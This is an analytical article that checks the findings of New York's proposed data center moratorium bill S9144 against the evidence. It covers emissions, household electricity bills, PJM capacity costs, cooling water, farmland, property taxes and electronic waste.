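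The likely explanation is that the researchers' carbon intensities cover only plants that burn fuel, whereas the national average also counts nuclear, hydroelectric, wind and solar plants. This fits their methods, where they call the PJM value "combustion CI" (carbon intensity). If so, their emissions totals are also too high. The 2024 study attributed 105.59 million tons of carbon dioxide equivalent to data centers, but at the national average intensity, the same electricity would have produced about 71 million tons.

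The United Nations University's worldwide totals for 2025, as Carrier Management reported them, also suggest a lower number. Emissions of 189 million tons from 448 TWh come to about 420 grams per kWh, even though many other countries burn more coal than the United States.

### Whether the national figure fits New York

New York has almost no use for a national average, because its own electricity differs so much from one part of the state to another. In 2025 fossil fuels produced 53 percent of the electricity generated in the state, close to the bill's 56 percent. But NYISO's production data split sharply by region:

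| Region, 2025 | Electricity produced | Share from gas and oil | Share from zero-emission sources |
|---|---|---|---|
| Western, central and northern New York | 67.6 TWh | 12% | 87% |
| Capital region, Hudson Valley, New York City and Long Island | 65.6 TWh | 94% | 4% |
| Whole state | 133.2 TWh | 53% | 46% |

The small remainder comes from plants that burn waste. The table also leaves out imported power and rooftop solar.

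The researchers' method uses the average power mix of a region. If the calculation included only upstate plants, a data center near Buffalo or Massena would appear to have very low emissions. A 200 MW site with a load factor of 70 percent uses 1.23 TWh a year. If gas supplied 12 percent of that, the site would be responsible for about 65,000 tons of carbon dioxide a year.

But a moratorium affects new data centers, so its effect on emissions depends on which power plants would produce more when one connects. Upstate nuclear and hydroelectric plants already sell nearly everything they can produce. If a new data center takes some of that power, less flows south, and gas plants elsewhere make up the difference. If gas plants supplied all the extra electricity, the same 200 MW site would add about 530,000 tons a year, eight times as much.

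The true figure will often be nearer the higher one. Gas plants frequently set the wholesale price in New York, so they are often the ones that respond when demand changes. But when the transmission lines running south are full, a data center upstate may use wind power that would otherwise go to waste. Guidi and colleagues acknowledge that their method does not measure these effects and recommend a different one for deciding where to put a new data center. Neither the 56 percent nor the 48 percent figure measures how much pollution S9144 would have prevented.

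### Finding 5: renewable power and old fossil plants

In Finding 5, the sponsors wrote that data centers often "capture" new wind and solar projects that would otherwise have let the state close fossil plants or use them less. This was their answer to an argument developers might make. Large technology companies buy a lot of renewable electricity, and a developer could claim that a data center with a contract for it adds no emissions.

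Whether that is true depends on what would have happened without the contract. Suppose a data center buys the whole output of a new wind farm. If the wind farm would have been built anyway, other customers would have used its power, and fossil plants must now serve them. The data center can report using clean power even though it has raised the state's emissions. If the developer needed the contract to get a loan, the new supply offsets at least part of the new demand. It may not offset all of it, since the data center also needs power on windless nights.

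There is evidence for both cases in New York. Since 2019, more than 100 clean energy projects with over 14,000 MW of capacity have completed NYISO's connection process, but only 14, with 4,561 MW, are under construction. NYISO lists financing among the obstacles, and a long-term contract with a data center could help with that. It also lists permits and scarce equipment, which a contract would do little about, and data centers would then compete with everyone else for a limited number of projects.

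Food & Water Watch's fact sheet refers to data centers when making this argument, but it cites a 2023 paper on whether Bitcoin mining can increase renewable capacity. The paper's result may not apply to AI data centers. Bitcoin mines can shut down when electricity is expensive, whereas operators of AI data centers plan to keep them running at such times, according to the same fact sheet.

The group also questions whether data centers could generate their own power, as Hochul has suggested. It calculates that a 500 MW site would need a wind farm more than four times as large as the state's largest, or a solar farm twelve times as large, plus batteries. That is a serious obstacle to putting all the generation and storage on site, though a developer could also contract with several projects elsewhere.

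The other half of the finding, that high demand keeps old plants open, is easier to support. NYISO concluded in early 2026 that two groups of aging generators in New York City, Gowanus and Narrows, had to run past their planned retirement because the city would otherwise be short of power. During a three-day heat wave in June 2025, old gas turbines like these produced about 2.5 percent of the energy from the city's power plants but 28 percent of their nitrogen oxides, which contribute to smog. Data centers were not the main reason for keeping Gowanus and Narrows open, but a large new load in the wrong place could have the same effect. The sponsors' word "often" goes further than this evidence, since nobody has measured how often data centers' renewable contracts delay a closure.

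### Finding 6: the conflict with the climate law

According to finding 6, the growth of data centers "is inconsistent with New York's climate commitments". The main commitment is the Climate Leadership and Community Protection Act of 2019, which set limits on the state's greenhouse gas emissions and required an electricity system with zero emissions by 2040. The act restricts emissions, not electricity use, so a data center that ran on new carbon-free power would not conflict with it. Whether the growth of data centers conflicts with the act depends on how quickly New York can build that power.

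According to Modo Energy's account of the NYISO forecast, large loads would use 15.6 TWh more a year by the mid-2030s than they did in 2025. Wind farms and grid-connected solar farms in New York produced 8.1 TWh in 2025, so meeting the increase from those sources would require new farms that produce nearly twice that much. If fossil plants met it instead, their output would rise by about 22 percent from the 2025 level, although the law requires it to fall to zero.

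New York was struggling to meet the law's targets before most of these data centers were proposed. The emissions rate of its power plants fell by 38 percent between 1999 and 2025, although it rose around the time the Indian Point nuclear plant closed. Full compliance would take more than 100 GW of new resources by 2044, according to NYISO, compared with 37.4 GW installed today. Most of the new resources would be needed to replace fossil plants and to power electric heating and vehicles.

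The law has already blocked some fossil-fuel projects. In 2021, DEC denied air permits for a new gas plant at Danskammer, in the Hudson Valley, because it found the plant inconsistent with the state's climate targets. If DEC continues to refuse such permits, new data centers would put more strain on existing plants. If it approves new gas plants to supply them, emissions could stay high for decades. In April, Food & Water Watch accused Hochul's administration of seeking to "gut" the law because the state could not build renewable energy fast enough. Faster growth in demand would make the targets harder to meet and add to the pressure to loosen them. But the sponsors leave out the possibility of new clean supply when they say flatly that this growth is inconsistent with the targets.

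## The bill's claim that data centers raise household electricity bills

In finding 7, the sponsors cited a Bloomberg analysis of wholesale prices, which found that 70 percent of the locations where prices had risen were within 50 miles of "significant data center activity". They also said that household electricity rates rose 13 percent nationally in 2025, "largely driven by the development of data centers". Official data show a smaller rise, and most of the evidence points to gas prices and grid spending as the main causes. But data centers have added billions of dollars to costs in the PJM grid, which includes New Jersey.

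### The Bloomberg analysis

Grid operators calculate separate wholesale electricity prices for thousands of points on the high-voltage network, and those prices diverge when the lines between the points are full. Bloomberg compared prices at these points over time and looked at how close each point was to data centers.

Semafor's *AI data centers drive surge in US electricity costs* (2025) put the number of locations in the tens of thousands. At some of those near data centers, power cost up to 267 percent more than five years earlier, though that was the extreme case. Futurism, a technology news site, gave 2020 as the starting year. The bill's sponsors, however, wrote of "year-on-year price increases", which would normally mean a comparison with the previous year.

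The starting year matters because 2020 was the first year of the pandemic. According to the federal Energy Information Administration (EIA), US energy prices then rose rapidly until 2022 as the economy recovered and Russia's invasion of Ukraine disrupted supplies. A comparison that starts in 2020 includes the effects of those events as well as any effect of data centers.

The 70 percent figure also lacks a comparison group. Data centers cluster around cities and major power lines, and so do the points where grid operators set prices. USAFacts cites a Pew Research estimate that 38 percent of Americans live within five miles of a data center. A 50-mile circle covers a hundred times the area of a five-mile one. If 70 percent of pricing points were within 50 miles of a large group of data centers, about 70 percent of the price increases would occur there even if data centers had no effect. To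 show an effect, the sponsors would need to compare how often prices rose near data centers with how often they rose farther away.

Better evidence of a local effect comes from *The Effects of Load Growth on Electricity Prices in the United States* (Rivera Rivota, Weigelt and Simon Guevara, 2026), a Columbia University literature review supported by Google's philanthropic arm. It describes an analysis that compared areas near data centers with areas more than 150 miles away. Being near data centers was associated with local wholesale price increases of up to 20 percent. Household bills would rise by a smaller percentage, because wholesale energy is only part of the bill. If it made up 40 percent, a 20 percent increase in the wholesale price would raise the bill by 8 percent.

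### Where the 13 percent may come from

The sponsors gave no source for the 13 percent, but it closely matches the rise in the average household price between January and October 2025. YCharts' *US Average Retail Price of Electricity in the Residential Sector* lists a January price of 15.94 cents per kWh. Its *US Electric Utility Residential Retail Price*, which uses EIA's monthly data, lists 17.98 cents for October, an increase of 12.8 percent. The energy reporter Jason Plautz wrote in late 2025 that rates were up 12.5 percent since January but that the average for the year had risen only 5 percent.

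Household electricity prices per kWh are usually low in January. In 2022, for example, the price fell from 16.19 cents in September to 14.94 cents in December. A comparison between January and October therefore includes both the usual seasonal rise and the lasting increase.

The 13 percent could also come from an EIA forecast that the average US electricity price would rise by that much over the three years from 2022 to 2025. The consumer price index for electricity, another official measure, rose 6.3 percent in the year to January 2026, according to FOX 10 Phoenix's *Americans hit with soaring electricity bills as price hikes outpace inflation nationwide*.

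| Measure | Period | Increase |
|---|---|---|
| Average household price, whole year | 2024 to 2025 | 5% |
| Average household price, same month | October 2024 to October 2025 | 5.2% |
| Consumer price index for electricity | January 2025 to January 2026 | 6.3% |
| Average household price, same month | January 2025 to January 2026 | 9.5% |
| Average household price, different months | January to October 2025 | 12.8% |
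| Average US price, EIA forecast | 2022 to 2025 | 13% |

The size of the increase is better supported than the sponsors' explanation for it. *U.S. wholesale day-ahead electricity prices rose in 2025* (EIA, 2026) attributes most of the rise in wholesale prices to more expensive natural gas. The largest increase was in New England, which is not one of the country's main data center regions. Data centers add to the demand for gas, however, so they account for some of the increase.

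Spending on the grid has also pushed up rates. Rivera Rivota and colleagues report that investor-owned utilities asked regulators for a record $18.2 billion in increases in 2025, up from $8.2 billion in 2019. The utilities wanted the money for aging equipment and protection against extreme weather, as well as for new demand. Rhodium Group, a research firm, lists data centers as one of several pressures on prices, along with gas exports, wars and costlier wind and solar power.

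### How a large load changes other customers' bills

A household pays for the electricity it uses and for the network that delivers it. A data center can raise the price of electricity, and it can raise or lower what each customer pays for the network.

In a wholesale energy market, the grid operator calls on the cheapest power plants first and adds more expensive ones until supply meets demand. The last plant it needs sets the price for all of them. If a new data center forces the operator to add a plant that charges $55 per MWh when the most expensive one had charged $50, existing customers also pay the extra $5 per MWh, although they use no more electricity than before.

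Capacity payments can rise even faster. When a region has few plants to spare at peak demand, a small increase in expected demand can raise the price sharply. In PJM, the price of a megawatt of capacity rose from $29 a day for 2024 (about $10,600 a year) to $334 a day for 2027 (about $122,000 a year), according to Rivera Rivota and colleagues. Without a temporary cap, it would have reached nearly $530 a day.

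A data center may also need new lines and substations. But it helps pay for the existing network, and much of that network's cost stays the same no matter how much electricity it carries. Whether other customers gain depends on which effect is larger.

A hypothetical utility's grid costs $1 billion a year and delivers 10 TWh, so the average charge is 10 cents per kWh. A data center then adds 2 TWh of sales. The table shows how three possible upgrade costs would change the average charge and the bill of a household that uses 576 kWh a month, the figure Krueger's office used for New York.

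| Upgrades, per year | Total grid cost | Electricity delivered | Average charge per kWh | Household's monthly charge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No data center | $1.0 billion | 10 TWh | 10.0 cents | $57.60 |
| $100 million | $1.1 billion | 12 TWh | 9.2 cents | $52.80 |
| $200 million | $1.2 billion | 12 TWh | 10.0 cents | $57.60 |
| $400 million | $1.4 billion | 12 TWh | 11.7 cents | $67.20 |

An upgrade that costs $200 million leaves the average unchanged, because 2 TWh would bring in that much at the old rate of 10 cents. A cheaper upgrade lowers the average, and a more expensive one raises it.

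These figures apply only if everyone pays the same rate, which is rarely true. If the upgrades cost $100 million but the data center negotiates a rate of 4 cents, it pays only $80 million. Other customers cover the remaining $1.02 billion of the total cost, and their rate rises to 10.2 cents even though the average has fallen. If regulators instead charge the data center for the whole of a $400 million upgrade, everyone else still pays 10 cents. How regulators divide the cost can therefore affect other customers' rates as much as the size of the cost.

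Those rules are often hard for outsiders to check. Rivera Rivota and colleagues summarize a report arguing that utilities classify new transmission lines as improvements for everyone, then spread the cost across all customers. Utilities also sign confidential contracts with data centers, so consumer advocates often cannot tell whether a discounted rate covers the cost of service. Utilities earn a return on what they invest, which gives them a reason to favor large projects.

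### Evidence that growing demand has lowered prices

The best-known study that conflicts with the sponsors' claim is *Factors influencing recent trends in retail electricity prices in the United States* (Wiser, O'Shaughnessy and colleagues, 2025), from Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory. It examines why prices rose more in some of the 48 contiguous states than in others between 2019 and 2024. It uses regression, a statistical method, to estimate the separate effects of eight factors, including growth in electricity sales, rooftop solar, renewable energy requirements and exposure to gas prices. The laboratory's researchers also produced a companion report with the consulting firm Brattle.

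Wiser and colleagues found that a 10 percent increase in a state's electricity sales was associated with an inflation-adjusted price about 0.6 cents per kWh lower, with a standard error of 0.1 cents. The link was among the most stable in their study. They explain that much of utilities' recent spending went into repairing or replacing existing lines, which they would have had to do anyway, so states with growing sales could spread those fixed costs over more kilowatt-hours.

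The study measured growth in all electricity use, not just use by data centers. It had only 48 observations, and part of the link may exist because high prices lead customers to use less electricity. Wiser and colleagues think this effect is small over five years.

The result applies to the average price across homes, businesses and factories, which is a more serious limit for judging finding 7. When the researchers looked at household prices alone, the effect was smaller and no longer statistically significant. Commercial customers led the growth in demand, and regulators tended to divide costs in ways that favored large customers. The study is therefore good evidence against a general rule that growth in demand raises prices, but it only weakly supports the claim that data centers have cut household bills.

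A 2026 update had largely the same findings, according to Brattle's *Electricity Price Trends* (2026). Average US prices rose 2.6 percent more than inflation from 2024 to 2025, after roughly keeping pace with it since 2019, according to the trade publication Utility Dive's (2026) account of the update. Household rates rose 33 percent between 2019 and 2025 before adjusting for inflation, compared with 26 percent for commercial customers and 27 percent for industrial ones. Rivera Rivota and colleagues point out that prices in Virginia and Texas, both data center hubs, had fallen in real terms but rose in 2025.

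Their review also covers a study of large data centers in California, Oregon, Virginia and Mississippi, which found that they paid at least as much as it cost to serve them. In 2025, a typical 100 MW data center paid about $3.4 million more than it cost to serve. If a utility passed all of that on to one million household customers, each would save about $3.40 a year. The benefit depends on regulators making data centers pay up front for the upgrades they need.

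### Evidence that data centers have raised costs in PJM

The strongest evidence for the sponsors comes from Monitoring Analytics, the independent company that monitors PJM's markets. Its *Market Monitor Report* (2026) estimates that without existing and forecast data centers, customers would have paid $6.3 billion less in the $16.4 billion capacity auction for the year beginning in June 2028. Over the last four auctions, they would have paid $29.4 billion less, or 46 percent of the total. The data center demand in PJM's forecasts rose from 7,927 MW to 21,470 MW across those auctions.

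Some of these costs have already reached the wholesale market. In the first half of 2026, wholesale power in PJM cost $114.50 per MWh, including transmission. It would have cost $103.40 without data centers' effect on capacity payments, so data centers raised the total by about 11 percent. If suppliers pass the increase on evenly, a household that uses 576 kWh a month pays about $6.40 more each month, or roughly 6 percent of what it would pay at the average US rate. So even in PJM, the measured effect is about half the national increase that the sponsors attributed mainly to data centers.

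The full effect could be larger than the monitor's estimate, which Utility Dive noted in August leaves out any increase in energy or transmission costs. Energy contributed most to the rise in PJM's wholesale costs between the first half of 2025 and the first half of 2026, adding $23.47 per MWh, compared with $13.22 for capacity. Monitoring Analytics did not estimate how much of the energy increase came from data centers. According to an analysis cited by Rivera Rivota and colleagues, utilities in seven PJM states charged customers $4.3 billion in 2024 for transmission projects needed to connect data centers.

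Other researchers put more of the blame on PJM. In August 2026, Boswall, Knuhtsen and Eliahou Ontiveros argued in *Full of Cold Air* that errors in PJM's model of how much capacity it needs will have cost customers $12 billion between 2025 and 2027. They work for SemiAnalysis, a research firm that sells its own model of the grid to clients. Even if they are right, data centers could still have raised bills, because a flawed auction can increase the cost of meeting any new demand.

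Slow construction of power plants makes the problem worse. High capacity prices should encourage companies to build, but *An Investigation of PJM's Capacity Market* (Lahvis, Kogishi and colleagues, 2026), a report by New Jersey's utility regulator, found that obstacles outside the market were holding back new supply. The report cites a PJM forecast that peak summer demand will grow from 156 GW in 2026 to 183 GW by 2030. When supply can't keep up with demand, customers pay more without getting many new plants.

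The PJM results do not contradict the Berkeley study, whose data end earlier. The first auction in which the monitor measured data centers' effect set prices from June 2025. Many states had spare generating capacity during the period the study covers, whereas PJM's recent auctions reflect a shortage. Wiser and colleagues warn that the relationship they found might not hold if demand grows rapidly across the country.

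### New York's own bills

New York's electricity prices have risen faster than the national average. According to Food & Water Watch, household rates there increased 44 percent from 2020 to 2025, compared with 32 percent nationally. The Berkeley update found that the state's average price rose by more than 2 cents per kWh after inflation between 2019 and 2025. Earthjustice claimed in *NYS Legislature Passes Data Center Moratorium* that New Yorkers were "already paying triple for energy from previous years", which can't be true of household electricity rates if they rose by 44 percent.

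Data centers are unlikely to have caused most of the increase in household electricity bills. New York's large loads, including factories, together used only about 2.5 percent of the state's electricity in 2025. Food & Water Watch cites the state's experience with cryptocurrency mining as evidence that new demand raises prices. Mining may have raised prices near large mines, but the industry was small statewide.

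Falling sales are a better explanation for part of the rise. Utility Dive reported that, according to the Berkeley update, lower electricity sales had magnified price increases in New York. When sales fall, utilities spread their fixed costs over fewer kilowatt-hours. If sales in the example above fell from 10 TWh to 9.5 TWh, the average charge would rise from 10 cents to about 10.5 cents without any new spending.

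Rooftop solar contributes to this by reducing the electricity that its owners buy from the grid. Wiser and colleagues estimated that growth in rooftop solar equal to 5 percent of a state's electricity sales was associated with prices 1.1 cents per kWh higher. In states where utilities had to obtain more renewable power, those requirements added about 0.4 cents per kWh, and more in parts of the Northeast. These figures are averages across states, not measurements for New York. New York also depends heavily on gas, so its wholesale electricity prices rise when gas prices do.

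The effect of future data centers on New York's electricity bills is uncertain, because conditions in the state partly resemble those in the Berkeley study and partly those in PJM. NYISO forecasts that large loads will grow by the mid-2030s by roughly a tenth of the state's 2025 electricity use. If the relationship in the Berkeley study still held, the average price would be about 0.6 cents per kilowatt-hour lower than without that growth, though households might see little of the benefit.

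But New York has little spare generating capacity, the condition that made new demand so expensive in PJM. A data center's effect on household bills would depend heavily on its location. One in northern New York that needed few grid upgrades could help pay for existing lines, while one in or near New York City would add demand where the shortage is worst.

New York may be less likely than PJM to charge customers for data centers that don't yet exist. PJM buys most of its capacity a full year at a time and well in advance, so its auctions depend on forecasts. New York's auctions cover a season or a month at a time, so speculative projects are less able to affect the price. Once a large data center was running, however, its demand would add to the capacity the state needs.

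### Who pays if a project fails

A developer that cancels before the utility starts building usually costs other customers little. The risk grows once the utility has spent money on equipment it expects to use for decades. Suppose the utility in the example spends $200 million a year on upgrades for a data center that never opens. It has to recover $1.2 billion from 10 TWh of sales, so the average charge rises from 10 cents to 12 cents per kWh. The household that uses 576 kWh a month pays $11.52 more. If the data center opens but uses only half the electricity it planned to, the charge is 10.9 cents.

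Projects can fall short for many reasons, including lost financing, changes in the AI market or more efficient computers. Demand has grown less than expected before. Rivera Rivota and colleagues report that US data centers' electricity use grew 24 percent between 2005 and 2010, then leveled off through 2015, largely because computing and cooling became more efficient. They also cite a warning that new power plants and lines may last 40 to 50 years, far longer than anyone can predict the industry's needs.

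Utility Dive reported that PJM's December 2025 capacity auction included $6.5 billion in costs from data centers, about $6.2 billion of it from sites that companies had not yet built. If some of those sites never open, customers will have paid for capacity they didn't need. In November 2026, the market monitor and state ratepayer advocates urged PJM to postpone its next auction until it removed data centers from the forecast (Howland, 2026, *PJM urged to delay base capacity auction until data centers cut*). The monitor wants data centers to buy their capacity in a separate auction, so that they bear the cost themselves.

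New York groups have raised the same concern. NYPIRG, a consumer and environmental advocacy group, wants safeguards so that residents are not left "holding the bag" when a data center fails or underperforms. Earthjustice argued in a July release (readMedia, *Governor Hochul*, 2026) that New Yorkers would pay for fossil-fuel infrastructure built for sites "that may never materialize".

That argument is stronger for power lines than for power plants. New York's utilities recover the cost of lines from customers through regulated rates, but private companies own most of the state's power plants. If one of them built a plant for a data center that never opened, its investors would normally take the first loss, and the extra supply might lower wholesale prices. Customers would be more exposed to the loss if the state had guaranteed the plant's income through a long-term contract.

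Regulators can limit the risk by requiring a developer to pay for upgrades in advance or to make minimum payments even if it uses no power. In the example, a guaranteed payment of $150 million a year would hold the other customers' rate to 10.5 cents after a cancellation, instead of 12. The guarantee has to come from a company that can afford it, since a subsidiary with no assets could go bankrupt. It also has to last long enough, because a 15-year contract for a line with a 40-year life leaves 25 years in which other customers could have to pay, unless someone else needs the line by then. The PSC has a proceeding on how to divide the costs of large loads, and the act the legislature passed in June addresses the issue through new rate classes.

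## The bill's figures on water, land and electronic waste

Findings 8 to 10 of the bill cover cooling water, farmland and discarded computers. The water figure is several times too high for what it is meant to measure. The electronic waste figure is a total for 2020 to 2030, but the bill presents it as a yearly amount. The finding on land contains no numbers, and the evidence for it is mixed.

### Finding 8: the water use of 18.5 million households

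According to finding 8, a tripling of data centers would use as much water as 18.5 million households "just for cooling the servers". The number comes from Food & Water Watch's *A No Brainer* (2025). The group took the same 300 TWh of AI electricity that produced the bill's figure of 28 million households, and assumed that cooling takes up to 2.4 gallons of water per kWh:

300 billion kWh × 2.4 gallons = 720 billion gallons a year

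This total covers only water used at the data centers. Food & Water Watch noted that power plants also use water, but did not include that water in the total.

For 18.5 million households, 720 billion gallons a year is about 107 gallons a day each. That is low because Food & Water Watch counted only indoor use, based on a standard that California agencies had recommended. In December 2025, the group's *50+ New York Groups Call for Moratorium on New Data Centers* (2025) still referred to "indoor needs", but its letter to Congress the same day left out the word "indoor", and so did the bill. EPRI, a research institute for the power industry, uses a comparison that implies about 30,000 gallons per person a year. At that rate, 720 billion gallons would supply fewer than 10 million households of average size.

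The figure of 2.4 gallons per kWh is a much bigger problem, because it describes a large data center in Arizona in summer. Food & Water Watch took it from *Making AI Less "Thirsty"* (Li, Yang and colleagues, 2023), which gave a range of 1 to 9 liters per kWh of server energy. The 2.4 gallons is the top of that range. Google's worldwide average over a full year was 1 liter per kWh, and Microsoft's US average was 0.55. At those rates, 300 TWh would take about 80 billion or 44 billion gallons. Food & Water Watch presented its total as a maximum, "as much as 720 billion gallons", but the sponsors wrote that a tripling "would require" that amount.

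Basic physics also suggests a lower number. Evaporating a liter of water removes about 0.67 kWh of heat, so a site that removed all its servers' heat this way would evaporate about 1.5 liters per kWh. For 300 TWh, that is roughly 120 billion gallons. Sites in hot, dry places can need more because they also have to cool the air they bring in, but few data centers operate in conditions like Arizona's summer all year.

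Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory's *2024 United States Data Center Energy Usage Report* (2024) estimated that US data centers consumed 66 billion liters (17.4 billion gallons) of water on site in 2023, and that power plants consumed nearly 800 billion liters to supply them with electricity. Water Foundation's *Water & Data Centers* (2026) gives a range for data centers' water use in 2030.

| Estimate | Water it counts | Billion gallons a year |
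|---|---|---|
| All data centers, 2023 | On site | 17 |
| Three times the 2023 level | On site | 52 |
| Water Foundation's range for 2030 | On site | 60–110 |
| Food & Water Watch's figure for AI, 2028 | On site | 720 |
| All data centers, 2023 | At power plants | 211 |
| Three times the 2023 level | On site and at power plants | 685 |

Tripling the 2023 level would take about 52 billion gallons for cooling, enough for 1.3 million households by Food & Water Watch's measure. The bill's figure would be close to right if it included water used by power plants, but the words "just for cooling the servers" exclude that water, and the closeness is a coincidence.

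The power plant figure is uncertain. *The Data Center Water Problem Is Soluble* (2026), from the technology policy think tank ITIF, points out that the Berkeley laboratory counted evaporation from hydroelectric reservoirs. Excluding hydropower, ITIF puts the average at 0.47 gallons per kWh for plants that run on heat, compared with the laboratory's 1.2 gallons for data centers' whole power supply. The difference matters in New York because dams supply much of the state's upstate electricity. A reservoir does not lose more water when a data center connects to the grid, so the laboratory's method would overstate the water use a new site adds.

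### Why saving water can cost electricity

Operators cool a data center by moving heat away from the servers with air or piped liquid, then releasing it outdoors. The second step uses most of the water.

In a cooling tower, some of the water evaporates and carries heat away, and the rest recirculates to absorb more. Minerals build up as water evaporates, so the operator can reuse the water only about 3 to 10 times before draining it and adding fresh water. Li and colleagues report that when the water quality is good, about 80 percent of the water a tower takes in evaporates. Other data centers blow outside air through the building and add water only when the air is too hot or too dry.

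A closed loop circulates the same fluid through sealed pipes. If the heat is released by dry coolers, which use radiators and fans, the site needs water only to fill the system and replace small losses. But an operator can connect the closed loop around the servers to a cooling tower outside. A site described as "closed-loop" may therefore still use a lot of water unless its outdoor equipment is also dry.

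Dry coolers usually need more electricity, because air removes heat less effectively than evaporating water does. The University of Georgia's *How Data Centers Impact Surface and Ground Waters* gives energy savings as a reason most large water-cooled sites use evaporation. The amount of extra electricity depends on the climate and the equipment.

Suppose a site's servers draw 100 MW all year. Evaporative cooling at 1 liter per kWh would use about 231 million gallons of water. Dry cooling would use almost none, but if it needed 10 percent more electricity, the site would draw another 10 MW on average. Even at ITIF's 0.47 gallons per kWh, generating that extra power would consume about 41 million gallons, so dry cooling would still save water overall.

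The extra electricity is harder to supply on hot afternoons, when dry coolers use the most power and the grid has the least spare capacity. *Small Bottle, Big Pipe* (2026), a paper on data centers and public water systems, warns that a shortage of water capacity on the hottest days can lead operators to use dry cooling, which adds to summer peaks in electricity demand. In and around New York City, where NYISO already expects power shortfalls, the added demand could be a worse problem than the water use that dry cooling avoids.

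S9144 required DEC to minimize both energy and water use but did not settle the conflict between them. A rule requiring dry cooling everywhere would have reduced water use but often increased energy use.

### Water use at New York sites

New York has no public inventory of its data centers' water use. Nationally, fewer than a third of data centers track their water consumption, according to For Love of Water (2026), a Great Lakes advocacy group. Most of the available figures for proposed sites are developers' forecasts.

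Two of the largest proposals would use little water for cooling. Stream US Data Centers wants to build a 500 MW site at STAMP, an industrial park in the Town of Alabama, between Buffalo and Rochester. The site would use 20,000 gallons of water a day, according to Investigative Post's *STAMP data center could jack up power bills* (2025). At 2.4 gallons per kWh, a 500 MW site running at full power would need almost 29 million gallons a day, over 1,400 times as much.

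The developer plans closed-loop air cooling, and the water appears to be mainly for restrooms. NY Renews' *Tell NYSDEC to Take Lead Agency Status for Project Double Reed*, a campaign page opposing the project, puts the project's sanitary wastewater at the same 20,000 gallons a day. In *Let's Talk About STAMP*, Rachel Barnhart, a legislator in neighboring Monroe County, compares the 20,000 gallons with the 30,000 used by Edwards Vacuum, another company at the park. Genesee County has committed 200,000 gallons a day to the whole park. Barnhart sees the project's power use as a trade-off for its low water use.

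TeraWulf proposes a data center of up to about 300 MW at a former power plant in Lansing, on Cayuga Lake. The company plans an air-cooled closed loop that would not draw lake water for routine cooling or discharge cooling water into the lake, according to *Lansing residents press TeraWulf on Cayuga Lake data center* (2026). The loop would still need water for the initial fill. Residents continued to ask about the lake at an open house on December 1.

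A data center can use more water than forecast. Food & Water Watch cites a Microsoft data center in the Netherlands that used more than 22 million gallons in 2021, over four times what the company and the municipality had told residents to expect. A developer could also change its cooling design after approval unless the permit limited water use.

Water use varies widely among data centers, so others that New York might get could differ from these two. The Pacific Institute (2026), a water research organization, found that individual sites withdraw from 270 gallons to 3.9 million gallons a day. EPRI estimates that a 150 MW hyperscale site could consume about 340,000 gallons a day. That would be more than all the water Genesee County has set aside for STAMP, but a tiny share of the water in Lake Ontario, where Monroe County gets the water it sells to Genesee.

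National totals for data centers' water use are a poor guide to local harm in New York because the state has a wet climate. Rain and large lakes reduce the risk that a data center will exhaust its water source, but a town's treatment plant and pipes still have limited capacity. Public systems supply 97 percent of data centers' water nationally, according to the Water Foundation, and other customers can end up paying for upgrades. A large data center that uses evaporative cooling could therefore strain a small town's system even if the state as a whole has plenty of water.

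### Finding 9: farmland, land values and property taxes

In finding 9, the sponsors wrote that data centers turn farmland and woodland into industrial land "while driving up land values and property taxes". They gave no acreage, location or source.

STAMP gives some support to the first part. The park covers 1,243 acres of a rural town, and officials created new zoning districts for it. The Town of Alabama's *Supplemental Findings Statement* (2026), a draft review of the data center, estimates that the park would add about 490 acres of buildings, roads and other hard surfaces once full. The plan would preserve more than 640 acres of open space and sensitive land.

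But the environmental study for the park dates from 2012, long before Stream's proposal, and planners intended the land for factories. A moratorium on data centers would have left it available for other industrial buildings. The finding describes only some New York projects well. At Lansing, the developer would reuse a power plant property, and at Greenidge, the owner wants to convert a bitcoin mine.

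The statewide loss of farmland would probably be small. Stream's three buildings would have about 2 million square feet (46 acres) of floor space for 500 MW. At the same density, the bill's 9,000 MW would need about 820 acres. Even if the sites covered ten times that area, they would take about 8,200 acres in a state with more than six million acres of farmland. The effect on one farming town could still be serious, especially if developers chose its best soils.

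A data center project can raise some nearby land values and lower others. A developer who wants a large, flat site near a transmission line may pay far more than a farmer could, which raises the price of similar land. Homes close to the site may lose value if buyers expect noise or dislike the view. NY Renews' *Let's Tell STREAM, GCEDC, and Apollo What We Think* warns that the STAMP project "would drive down property values", while the sponsors predicted the opposite. Neither the campaigners nor the sponsors offered measurements.

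Property taxes depend on how much a town needs to raise and how much taxable property it has. Suppose a town raises $5 million from property worth $500 million, a rate of 1 percent. The owner of a $200,000 house pays $2,000. If a data center adds $100 million of taxable property and the budget stays the same, the owner's bill falls to about $1,667. If the data center is exempt but costs the town $200,000 a year in services, the bill rises to $2,080. Higher land values alone would not increase the total the town collects, but they could shift more of it onto owners whose land gained the most value.

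The developer of an earlier, 250 MW version of the STAMP project sought exemptions of about $462.5 million in sales tax and $9 million in mortgage tax, according to Video News Service's *GENESEE COUNTY/GCEDC Board approves $6.3 billion Data Center in Alabama* (2025). The county's development agency expected the project to bring in $218.4 million in local revenue over 20 years, less than half the value of the exemptions.

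That comparison does not prove that local taxpayers would lose money. The state and the county share sales tax revenue, and neither would have collected tax on the servers if Stream had built elsewhere. If Stream would have come anyway, the state and county gave up that revenue unnecessarily. The projected local revenue, about $11 million a year, could lower other property owners' taxes or pay for services. This case does not support a general claim that data centers raise property taxes.

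### Finding 10: server lifespans and electronic waste

According to finding 10, AI hardware lasts two to five years, and the AI boom will generate "up to 5 million tons of e-waste annually by 2030". The likely source is a 2024 paper by Wang and colleagues in *Nature Computational Science*. *E-Waste-Bench* (2026) restates their result, that servers for generative AI could add 1.2 to 5.0 million tons of waste between 2020 and 2030. The bill misstates the highest total for the whole period as an annual figure.

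The corresponding yearly maximum is 2.5 million tons in 2030, half the bill's number. Asaf Tzachor, one of the paper's co-authors, told Frontline that this would happen only "if no waste reduction measures are implemented". Both figures are for the world, not New York or the United States. The world produced 62 million tons of electronic waste in 2022 and may produce 82 million in 2030, so AI servers would account for at most about 3 percent of the 2030 total.

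The estimate also depends heavily on how long operators keep their servers. Wang and colleagues assumed three years, according to *Garbage Out*, a summary of the research. More recent evidence points to longer use. The Berkeley laboratory's update, *United States Data Center Energy Usage Report* (Smith, Hubbard and colleagues, 2026), uses an average of 5.7 years for conventional servers and five years for AI servers, and tests values from 4 to 5.5 years for the AI servers.

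The sponsors' range is therefore too short for typical servers, though not for every component. Smith and colleagues cite reports that some AI hardware lasts only one to three years, along with clear evidence that other servers run for more than five. Operators may also replace a chip or drive while the rest of the server keeps working.

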